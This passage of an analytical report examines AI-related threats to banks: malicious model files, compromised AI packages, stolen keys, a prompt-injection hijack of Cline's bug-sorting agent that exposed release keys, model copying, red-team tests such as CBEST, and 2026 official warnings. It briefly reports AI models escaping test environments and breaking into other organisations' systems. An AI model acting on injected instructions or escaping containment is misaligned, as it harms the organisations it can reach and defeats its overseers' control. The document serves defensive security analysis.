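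FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* warned that the stolen data could help criminals impersonate people or guess passwords at FINRA's member firms. FINRA knew of several affected vendors that those firms used, and it contacted the firms directly. The attackers wanted what the chat agent could reach, and they did not have to fool its language model to get it. A bank that lists its models but not their connections would therefore have trouble telling whether this attack affected it.

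### Malicious models, hijacked agents and copied models

Trail of Bits, a security company, demonstrated the danger of storing machine-learning models in pickle files in March 2021. In February 2024, the software company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, one of which gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded that one, so it is unclear how many of the 100 came from criminals. A year later, ReversingLabs found two more that Hugging Face's scanner had not detected, including the glockr1/ballr7 file whose hash appears in the STIX example above.

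Banks had about three years' notice, which is long for this field and enough time to act. For the last part of that period, they also had a safer file format to switch to.

Researchers publicly demonstrated prompt injection in September 2022, and within six months others had shown that instructions hidden in a web page or email could hijack a model. Most public cases since then have been demonstrations. One demonstration that led to a real attack involved Cline, a coding assistant whose developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to hijack that agent through the title of a bug report and reach the keys for releasing new versions of Cline.

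Eight days later, someone used a stolen key to release a version of Cline that secretly installed another AI agent on users' computers. Khan believes the thief got the key by copying the method. Cline's developers had received a specific warning before the release and acted on most of it, fixing the sorting agent but failing to cancel the right key. A bank whose programmers used Cline could do little with Khan's warning except stop updating the software.

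Researchers first copied models through commercial online services in 2016. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers exceed. Anthropic could find the pattern because it ran the service that all the accounts used.

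These companies wanted to build competing language models, and the reports don't mention anyone copying a bank's model. A fraudster has a different motive and needs far fewer queries, so these cases are only weak evidence about attacks on credit or fraud scoring models.

### Lead times compared

The table measures lead time from the first public warning that described the weakness, even if few people could have used the warning at the time.

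| Case | First public warning | First recorded attack | Lead time | Specific enough to act on? | Known effect on banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files | March 2021 | February 2024 (date of JFrog's report) | About 3 years | Yes, avoid pickle files | None public |
| ShadowRay | 28 November 2023 | 5 September 2023 | Minus 12 weeks (plus 12 weeks for the first miner noticed) | Yes, keep Ray off the internet | None named |
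| ShadowRay 2.0 | 28 November 2023 | Possibly September 2024 | 9 to 10 months | Yes, the same advice | None named |
| Stolen keys to AI services | December 2023 | May 2024 (date of Sysdig's report) | About 5 months | Yes, search code for keys | None public |
| Drift's connections | 20 August 2025 | 8 August 2025 | Minus 12 days | Yes, but only to limit the damage | Several vendors of FINRA firms |
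| LiteLLM packages | 19 March 2026, for the group's attack on Trivy | 24 March 2026 | 5 days, or about a day for the reused domain | Partly | Financial firms among CloudSEK's possible victims |
| Prompt injection against Cline | September 2022 for the technique, 9 February 2026 for Cline | 17 February 2026 | Over 3 years, or 8 days | Yes, for Cline's developers | None public |
| Mass querying of language models | 2016 | January 2025 (date of OpenAI's statement) | About 8 years | Hardly, because the queries look normal | None public |

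The warning with the longest lead time was the least useful. Nobody in 2016 could have told a bank which model an attacker would copy or when, and keeping staff on alert for eight years would have wasted a lot of money. The warnings about pickle files and Ray were more useful because they came with a cheap fix that worked without knowing when an attack would come.

When specific warnings came early, people often failed to act on them or acted on only part of them. Faster threat feeds would not have helped the owners of 200,000 exposed Ray servers. Faster feeds might have helped more with LiteLLM, although a bank that waited a day before installing any new package would have been safe without a feed.

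Several dates in the table are also too late, because they are when a security company published its findings. The attacks probably began earlier, so the true lead times are shorter.

### Attacks on banks' own models

No bank appears to have publicly confirmed that someone poisoned a model it was using, or that an attacker deliberately learned to evade its fraud-scoring or credit model. The ATLAS case studies counted earlier include no such case either.

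Attackers have used deepfakes against identity checks in working financial systems, which is a form of evasion attack. Hong Kong police described a gang that used eight stolen identity cards in 2023 to apply for 90 loans and 54 bank accounts, and used deepfakes to fool facial recognition at least 20 times. In 2024, the security company Group-IB reported more than 1,100 attempts to get deepfake photographs past the identity check for loans at one Indonesian financial institution. These attacks became public through a criminal investigation and a vendor's report.

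A successful attack on fraud scoring is much harder to recognise, because it usually looks like ordinary card fraud.

Even a bank that recognises an attack may prefer not to make it public. Large European banks must report major incidents to their supervisors, but the supervisors don't normally publish the reports.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Suppose banks notice one in five attacks on their models, recognise a quarter of those as more than ordinary fraud, and make a tenth of the recognised ones public. The public would then hear about one attack in 200. The chance that none had become public would be 61% after 100 attacks and below 1% after 1,000. On these invented figures, the lack of public reports makes thousands of attacks unlikely but is compatible with dozens.

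Attacks on these models may also really be rare. For a criminal, persuading a customer to make the payment is easier than poisoning a model and needs no data science. The LiteLLM and ShadowRay attacks became public because outsiders could see the malicious packages and the open servers, while only a bank and perhaps its vendor can see its fraud model's records. The difference in publicity therefore doesn't show that attackers prefer software packages to fraud models, though they may.

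### Claude Mythos and the warnings of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find software flaws faster than earlier models or human experts. Banks had to respond that month, before they knew of any criminals using such abilities, because an attacker who had them might exploit a flaw before banks could patch it. The threat is mainly from attacks carried out with AI, but it extends to a bank's own models because they run on ordinary software.

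The heads of several big banks met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell and Anthropic executives to discuss the risk, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Large banks also got an early look at Mythos, and community banks worried that they would face the same threat without it. Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reported in May that smaller banks were relying on intelligence from larger ones. In June, an executive order directed federal agencies to help community banks get access to advanced models and security tools.

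FS-ISAC published *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) 12 days after the announcement. The paper contains nine recommendations and no indicators, which is reasonable because there was no known attack to take indicators from. It advises firms to patch internet-facing systems first, fix flaws in days instead of weeks, replace software that no longer gets updates, and plan to contain an attack before the response team has assembled.

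Much of this would have been good advice in any year. The more distinctive recommendation is to assume that attackers are exploiting, or are about to exploit, every flaw. In the test of exploit forecasts from October 2023, attackers exploited only about 2.8% of known flaws within 30 days. FS-ISAC argues that this share was low because attackers had limited time, and that AI removes this limit. The argument is plausible, and measuring whether the share has risen would help test it.

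Another recommendation is to wait before adopting new open-source software or models, so that others can find problems first. This would have protected a bank from the LiteLLM attack, which happened 26 days before the advisory. But waiting conflicts with the advice to patch within days, since an automatic update can deliver either a fix or a malicious package. A bank could quickly install updates that fix a known flaw and delay the rest, but it would need someone to check which updates contain such a fix.

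FS-ISAC wrote that banks had an "unknown window" before attackers gained the new capabilities. That was honest, but a bank deciding how much other work to postpone would want at least a rough range of how long it might be.

Official warnings followed. The British authorities issued guidance in May, and in June the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies said that advanced AI would transform attack and defence within months. The IMF published *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) on 29 June. The paper's main concern for financial stability is that each breach could spread further and do more damage because so many firms share the same suppliers.

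In July, the ESRB, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The report acknowledges that data on real-world use of the models are limited, but finds that the available evidence consistently shows the models can discover many serious flaws. This supports the claim about what the models can do, but is much weaker evidence of what criminals will do with them.

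The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *A Mythos moment?* on 20 July 2026. The bulletin accepts that the models help defenders too, but argues that the costs may favour attackers, who need only one flaw that works, while a bank has to find and fix many and test every fix. It says the medium-term outcome depends on who can use the best tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what each side stands to gain. An intelligence team could track all of these, for example by watching whether criminal forums offer access to models as capable as Mythos.

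Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers on 28 August. The FSB (2026), summarizing the letter, calls cyber risk the most immediate concern about advanced AI. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, adds that Bailey wants firms to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines after an attack. A bank could test that ability without knowing who will attack it or how.

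By then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI called its own incident, which involved Hugging Face, a "warning shot".

Most of these statements respond to the same few models, and the officials who wrote them talk to one another, so they are not all separate confirmations. They also came after Mythos, so they are poor evidence that the sector saw it coming. There were earlier signs. Google reported in November 2024 that an AI agent had found an unknown flaw in widely used database software. A year later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. FS-ISAC's advisory came five months after Anthropic's report.

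### FS-ISAC's 2024 threats and what followed

FS-ISAC's papers date from February 2024, so their warnings can be checked against a longer period. According to Insurance Journal's summary, the threats they described were AI-written phishing emails, deepfakes, data poisoning and malicious language models. The papers also warned about bias and invented answers, which can occur without an attacker.

FS-ISAC's warnings about phishing and deepfakes were correct but were not really forecasts, because FS-ISAC said that criminals were already using language models to improve their emails and that fake audio had already persuaded customers to transfer money. Criminals had also been advertising malicious language models since 2023. However, the later attacks on identity checks suggest that FS-ISAC was right to expect more trouble from deepfakes.

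Data poisoning was the clearest prediction about banks' own models, and nearly three years later no bank has publicly confirmed a case. The prediction could still be right, because such an attack could easily stay hidden. But a bank that had spent its whole budget on defending against poisoning would have little public evidence to justify that choice, and might have been less ready for a stolen key or a malicious package.

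The article doesn't mention attacks through AI software packages, stolen access to AI services, or models that find software flaws, but it is a short summary of six papers, so the omission proves little. One of the papers was a questionnaire for AI suppliers, which could have prompted a bank to ask how a supplier protects its connections. On the whole, FS-ISAC was better at describing threats that had begun to appear than at predicting which would cause the most public incidents.

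### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

The lead-time table includes only cases where an attack happened. Once people know about an attack, they can nearly always find an earlier document that seems to have predicted it, and hindsight bias tends to make them overestimate how obvious the danger was.

The Ray flaw shows how strong the effect can be. Its severity score of 9.8 out of 10 looks like a clear warning only in retrospect. A security team that read about it in November 2023 had thousands of other flaws with similar scores to consider, and the October 2023 test showed that attackers exploit few such flaws in any one month. Ray's own maintainers also said this one wasn't a flaw.

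Some warnings about AI have not been followed by any known attack. In June 2025, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem and knew of no affected customers. In the Cline case, an attack came within days of a public warning about prompt injection, so neither case alone shows what such warnings usually lead to.

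A fair count needs a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knows the results. Suppose an intelligence team recorded 50 warnings about AI in a year. Five were followed by an attack on the system concerned, and the team's bank or its suppliers suffered three other attacks without warning. Precision would be 5 out of 50, or 10%, and coverage 5 out of 8, or 63%. Neither figure can be calculated from the lead-time table because it leaves out the warnings that weren't followed by an attack.

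A warning can also prevent or encourage the attack it describes. If every company had taken its Ray servers off the internet in November 2023, there might have been no mining campaign, and Bishop Fox's warning would now look like a false alarm. But a published method can also give criminals the idea. To separate these effects, the team would have to record what the bank did after each warning and look for similar organisations that did nothing.

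The most direct way to test foresight is to put a probability and a deadline on each warning. The Brier score measures the error as the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the attack happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If two of ten predicted attacks happen, a team that gave each an 80% chance scores 0.52, while a team that gave each a 20% chance scores 0.16. None of the official warnings of 2026 described here can be scored this way, and a statement that AI "may" change cyber risk is compatible with almost any outcome.

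## Simulated attacks and surveys of bank security staff

Too few attacks on banks' AI have been made public to show how ready any one bank is. A bank can learn more by paying specialists to attack it. In a threat-led test, the specialists use the methods of the bank's likely attackers against its live systems, without telling the staff who defend those systems. Researchers and regulators have also surveyed security staff about the attacks they have seen and the defences they have. So far, these tests and surveys cover conventional security much better than AI.

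### How a threat-led test works

The Bank of England started CBEST, its programme of threat-led tests, in 2014. TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published in 2018, follows much the same steps. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented example.

| Step | What happens | Example for a card-fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The bank and its regulator choose which services to test, and only a small control team at the bank knows | Card payments, including the model that scores them |
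| Intelligence | An outside company reports on the bank's likely attackers | A fraud ring that targets bank employees |
| Scenarios | The report becomes a few planned attacks | Take over an investigator's account and relabel frauds as genuine |
| Covert attack | Testers carry out the plans on live systems | Trick the investigator into giving up a password, then change some labels |
| Joint review | Testers and defenders compare records and replay parts of the attack | Find out which log recorded the changes and why nobody noticed |

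If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them help, such as a password that a patient attacker would eventually have stolen. The findings in the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* come from both the simulated attacks and assessments of how well each firm detected and responded to them.

DORA, the EU law that also permits threat sharing, requires firms that the authorities select to run these tests, normally at least once every three years. Each test must use live systems that support several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. Detailed rules from 2025 require at least 12 weeks of covert attack, then a joint exercise between testers and defenders. The European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU that year to match these rules.

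Neither CBEST nor DORA excludes AI. A model that scores card payments could be in scope for either, because it supports an important service. But testers choose targets to fit their scenarios, so a bank could go through several tests without anyone attacking its models.

Twelve weeks is long enough to test some attacks on a model. An attack like *FRAUD-RLA* would need about 48 payments a day to reach 4,000, and testers could make them with cards the bank issued for the test. Poisoning is harder to test because, if the bank retrains its model every quarter, false labels may have no effect until the test is over, when they would affect real customers. The testers could instead change a few labels, show that nobody noticed, and change them back. The bank could measure the likely damage by training a copy of the model on poisoned data.

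### What the latest British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, published in January 2026, covers 13 tests at banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure companies. It counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The testers exploited unpatched software, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets and shared folders. They also got past helpdesks that did too little to verify callers, and monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack.

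None of the published findings concerns an AI system. The Bank of England notes that firms increasingly rely on AI and that attackers can use it, but does not say whether any of the 13 tests included a model. It sorted the testers' methods using ATT&CK, not ATLAS. If a tester had relabelled fraud cases, the Bank would probably have listed this as data manipulation, with nothing to show that the data would train a model. The lack of AI findings is therefore not evidence that banks' models withstood an attack.

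Some of the ordinary weaknesses would help an attacker reach a model, though. Some firms had not properly separated their development systems from their live ones. If a bank trains its models on development systems, an intruder there could tamper with a model and then perhaps reach the live version. A coding assistant with access to shared folders could also find the passwords stored in them.

The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or a malicious insider. These are sensible choices for AI too, because the attacks on LiteLLM and Drift both went through suppliers and a corrupt investigator could tamper with labels. A bank could extend its usual scenarios to AI by changing only the target, for example by having the insider relabel frauds instead of stealing customer records.

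Firms in CBEST also rate their own threat intelligence, using an assessment from CREST, which accredits the testing companies. In 2025, their scores exceeded their targets in all four areas. Most firms gave their highest ratings to day-to-day operations, which include collecting, analysing and sharing intelligence. Planning and requirements scored lowest. This matters for AI because banks decide during planning whether analysts should ask about their AI models.

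The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* reported weaknesses in threat intelligence operations, mainly in connecting intelligence with firms' business lines. In 2025, most firms rated threat intelligence operations as their highest area. Firms may have improved, but the change could also come from a different mix of firms or from generous self-assessment.

Good intelligence helps little if nobody acts on it. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the firms had access to data on publicly known flaws but still left systems unpatched. The owners of exposed Ray servers made a similar mistake.

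### What a test can show about anticipation

Testers take their scenarios from an intelligence report, so they are unlikely to try an attack that the report missed. Suppose a bank faces ten equally likely kinds of attack next year. The intelligence company lists eight of them, and the testers try three. If the bank stops all three, it has learned something about 30% of the attacks it faces, but nothing about the two kinds missing from the report. Another test based on the same report would not cover those two either.

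EU rules require a bank to choose at least three scenarios and allow one of them to involve a forward-looking or even fictitious threat. This option would suit an attack on a fraud model, because an intelligence company can find almost no public record of such attacks, but someone still has to think of the attack.

The defenders do not see the intelligence report before the attack, so the test measures how well they detect an attack without a warning, but not how much a warning would have helped. The bank could test the effect of a warning during the joint review by showing the defenders the report and asking the testers to attack again. The testers would need to vary the attack, because the defenders would already know how the original worked.

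A bank could also use the test to check its own intelligence team. Before the test, the control team could ask the intelligence team for a list of the most likely attacks, a request routine enough not to reveal the test. If the outside company names eight threats and the bank's list has only five of them, the other three are worth discussing. Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence, since both teams may have read the same public reports.

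Testing one bank does not show how an attack would affect many at once. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Andrew Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". A poisoned fraud model from a vendor that supplies many banks could cause such disruption. DORA lets several firms test a shared technology supplier together, which would suit this scenario better than separate tests.

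Banks can try unusual scenarios cheaply, and without risk to live systems, in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an invented attack. In the Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in Financial Services* (2026), Jon Brickey, a security executive at Mastercard, describes more than eight years of inventing "crazy schemes" so that they would not come as a surprise. Brickey does not say how many of the schemes later happened, so it is hard to tell how well the exercises anticipated real attacks.

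### MITRE's scripted attack on a chatbot

MITRE's Secure AI project has scripted an exercise that simulates prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Cunningham and Dotter explain that the code uses Ansible, an automation tool, and lets users choose which language model to test. In May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for simulating attacks. Cunningham and Dotter give no results, so the exercise does not yet show how well chatbots resist the attack.

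A bank could simulate an attack on a copy of its chatbot that holds invented customer records. The attack would succeed if the chatbot revealed an account number it should keep secret. The bank could repeat the exercise whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

The bank has to test each version many times because a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. If the attack worked in 10 of 100 runs on the old model and 4 of 100 on the new one, the difference could easily be chance. With the same success rates over 1,000 runs each, the bank could be confident that the new model resists these particular prompts better.

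MITRE's exercise concerns the AI itself, unlike the published CBEST findings. But researchers have warned about prompt injection since 2022, so the exercise tests whether a bank has acted on an old warning rather than whether it can foresee a new attack. It is most useful for frequent checks between the larger tests.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report from the US Congress's audit office, describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in security research and tried them in test environments. Criminals who work this way could test a published technique while a bank's analysts are still reading about it.

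### What 14 security staff reported

Karaosman and colleagues used a literature review, interviews and a survey to study AI that financial firms use for threat intelligence, but some of their questions were about attacks on AI.

The researchers screened 330 publications and kept 12. Four found that machine learning was more accurate than fixed rules at tasks such as detecting card fraud. Only two analysed risks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. The search looked for publications that mentioned threat intelligence and had a term such as "fraud" or "phishing" in the abstract, so it would have missed many experiments on attacking financial models. The review therefore shows how little research there is on AI for threat intelligence in finance, but not how much there is on attacks.

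In February and March 2025, the researchers interviewed four people at banks and two at consultancies. They then received 14 survey responses. Eight respondents gave their sector as finance, three as IT, and the others as energy, education and professional services, although the researchers describe the respondents as coming from banks and consultancies.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
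| Use AI tools for cybersecurity every day | 8 of 14 | 57.1% |
| Expect AI tools to dominate financial cybersecurity within five years | 10 of 14 | 71.4% |
| Call trust in AI's recommendations a major challenge | 7 of 14 | 50.0% |
| Have met attacks such as evasion or data poisoning | 5 of 14 | 35.7% |
| Know of such attacks but have not met one | 8 of 14 | 57.1% |
| Have met misuse of AI systems that customers use | 4 of 14 | 28.6% |

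The paper's abstract gives a different figure for attacks on AI, stating that 28.6% (four people) had directly encountered "adversarial risks". In the results, that is the share who had encountered misuse of customer-facing AI, such as manipulating a chatbot to get sensitive information. The abstract also says 57.1% used AI infrequently, while the results give the same percentage for daily use. The results are more detailed and probably more reliable. For another question, about explaining AI to regulators, the paper reports shares of 33.3% and 58.3%. Those percentages are impossible with 14 people but fit four and seven out of 12, so two people probably skipped the question.

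Fourteen responses are far too few to estimate how common these attacks are. Even in a random sample, five out of 14 would be consistent with anywhere from about 13% to 65% of security staff having encountered one. This sample was not random, because people volunteered, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The researchers also sent the survey to the organisations where they had done their interviews, so several people could be describing the same attack. Six of the 14 worked outside finance, so possibly none of the five who had encountered an attack worked at a bank. Some of the five may also have counted a minor incident, such as a scam email that got past a spam filter.

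The answers still justify follow-up questions. A researcher could ask the five people what the attacker did, how anyone noticed, and whether a warning would have helped, though non-disclosure agreements might prevent them from answering.

Karaosman and colleagues identify four recurring failures. In one, staff use public chatbots for quick intelligence tasks despite their employer's restrictions. An analyst might paste in details of an attack, and the bank would have no record of where those details went. In another, firms get AI features that vendors bundle with other products, then leave them switched off or use them only in tests. Any feature that is still reachable gives attackers another way in without helping the bank.

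The researchers also found that defenders sometimes underestimate how well attackers use AI. But 13 of the 14 people surveyed had encountered or knew of attacks such as evasion and poisoning. They may be aware of the danger in general but lack attack descriptions specific enough for planning.

The remaining failure is a lack of security for the AI models themselves. The researchers found that the models lacked monitoring, testing and enough records to satisfy an auditor. One interviewee complained that nobody really tells staff when a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured. Without that information, an analyst who sees a model's results change can't tell whether somebody tampered with it or the vendor updated it. Karaosman and colleagues recommend testing models before release against evasion and poisoning, where relevant, and keeping a way to return to an earlier version.

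### Larger surveys and expert panels

Surveys that cover more firms tend to ask much more about policies and plans than about attacks. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms rated cybersecurity as the highest systemic risk from AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because of third-party models. A firm that only partly understands its AI would struggle to tell its intelligence team which signs of an attack to look for.

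In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only around half of firms reported ongoing monitoring, which supports the finding about missing security. The survey had 105 full responses, so it is much stronger evidence than a survey of 14 people, although its data was also self-reported.

Spending plans suggest the gap may last. Only 34% of IT decision-makers in financial services planned to invest in securing the training of AI models over the next three years, according to Financial Reporter's *Financial services firms under-investing in AI security, new research warns*. This figure may overstate the problem, because a firm that buys all its models has no training of its own to protect, though it would still need to ask its vendors how they secure theirs.

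Brickey, by contrast, says almost all of the security effort goes into making AI products safe enough to sell and very little into using AI for defence. That may be true of a card network that sells AI services but not of a typical bank. Brickey also says that people review every flaw that advanced AI models find in the company's tests, and thinks this will be too slow against attackers who use AI. The Internet Security Alliance adds that institutions often share information without getting anything useful back in time. Brickey's views are those of one executive, and Mastercard has a commercial interest because it owns Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence.

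For its November 2026 report, GAO interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. The report covers AI in cyberattacks and defence generally, not attacks on banks' models. It finds no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI works for attack or defence. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. GAO's 16 policy options include better sharing of threat information and more environments for testing AI.

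It is hard for a bank to compare products because there are no agreed criteria, and test results go out of date. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, which is based on expert advice, warns that AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence are changing faster than people can measure them.

### Where staff accounts and test results disagree

The clearest disagreement is within CBEST. Firms rated their threat intelligence above target, and the Bank of England took their high scores for operations as a sign of well-established processes for detecting threats. But testers found that detection was too weak to catch attacks early. The scores and the tests do not measure quite the same thing, since an intelligence team can give a good warning that another team ignores. Where they conflict, the tests are better evidence because the firms scored themselves.

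Some recent attacks also support the testers' findings. GAO describes one from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and old stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. CBEST testers had found similar weaknesses, so a bank that fixed them would have been safer even if it had not foreseen that attackers would use AI.

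Five of the 14 people in Karaosman and colleagues' survey had encountered evasion or poisoning attacks, while CBEST's simulated attacks have produced no published findings about an AI system. The surveyed staff's reports may well be accurate, because staff can see incidents that their employers never publish. The lack of CBEST findings would be evidence against those reports only if the testers had attacked an AI model.

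A bank could compare its staff's survey answers with the results of a simulated attack. Before a threat-led test, the control team could ask the people who run the fraud model how quickly they would notice if someone relabelled 20 frauds as genuine. The testers would then relabel 20 invented cases. If the staff had answered "within a week" and nobody noticed in 12 weeks, the bank would know that it had relied on a check that did not work.
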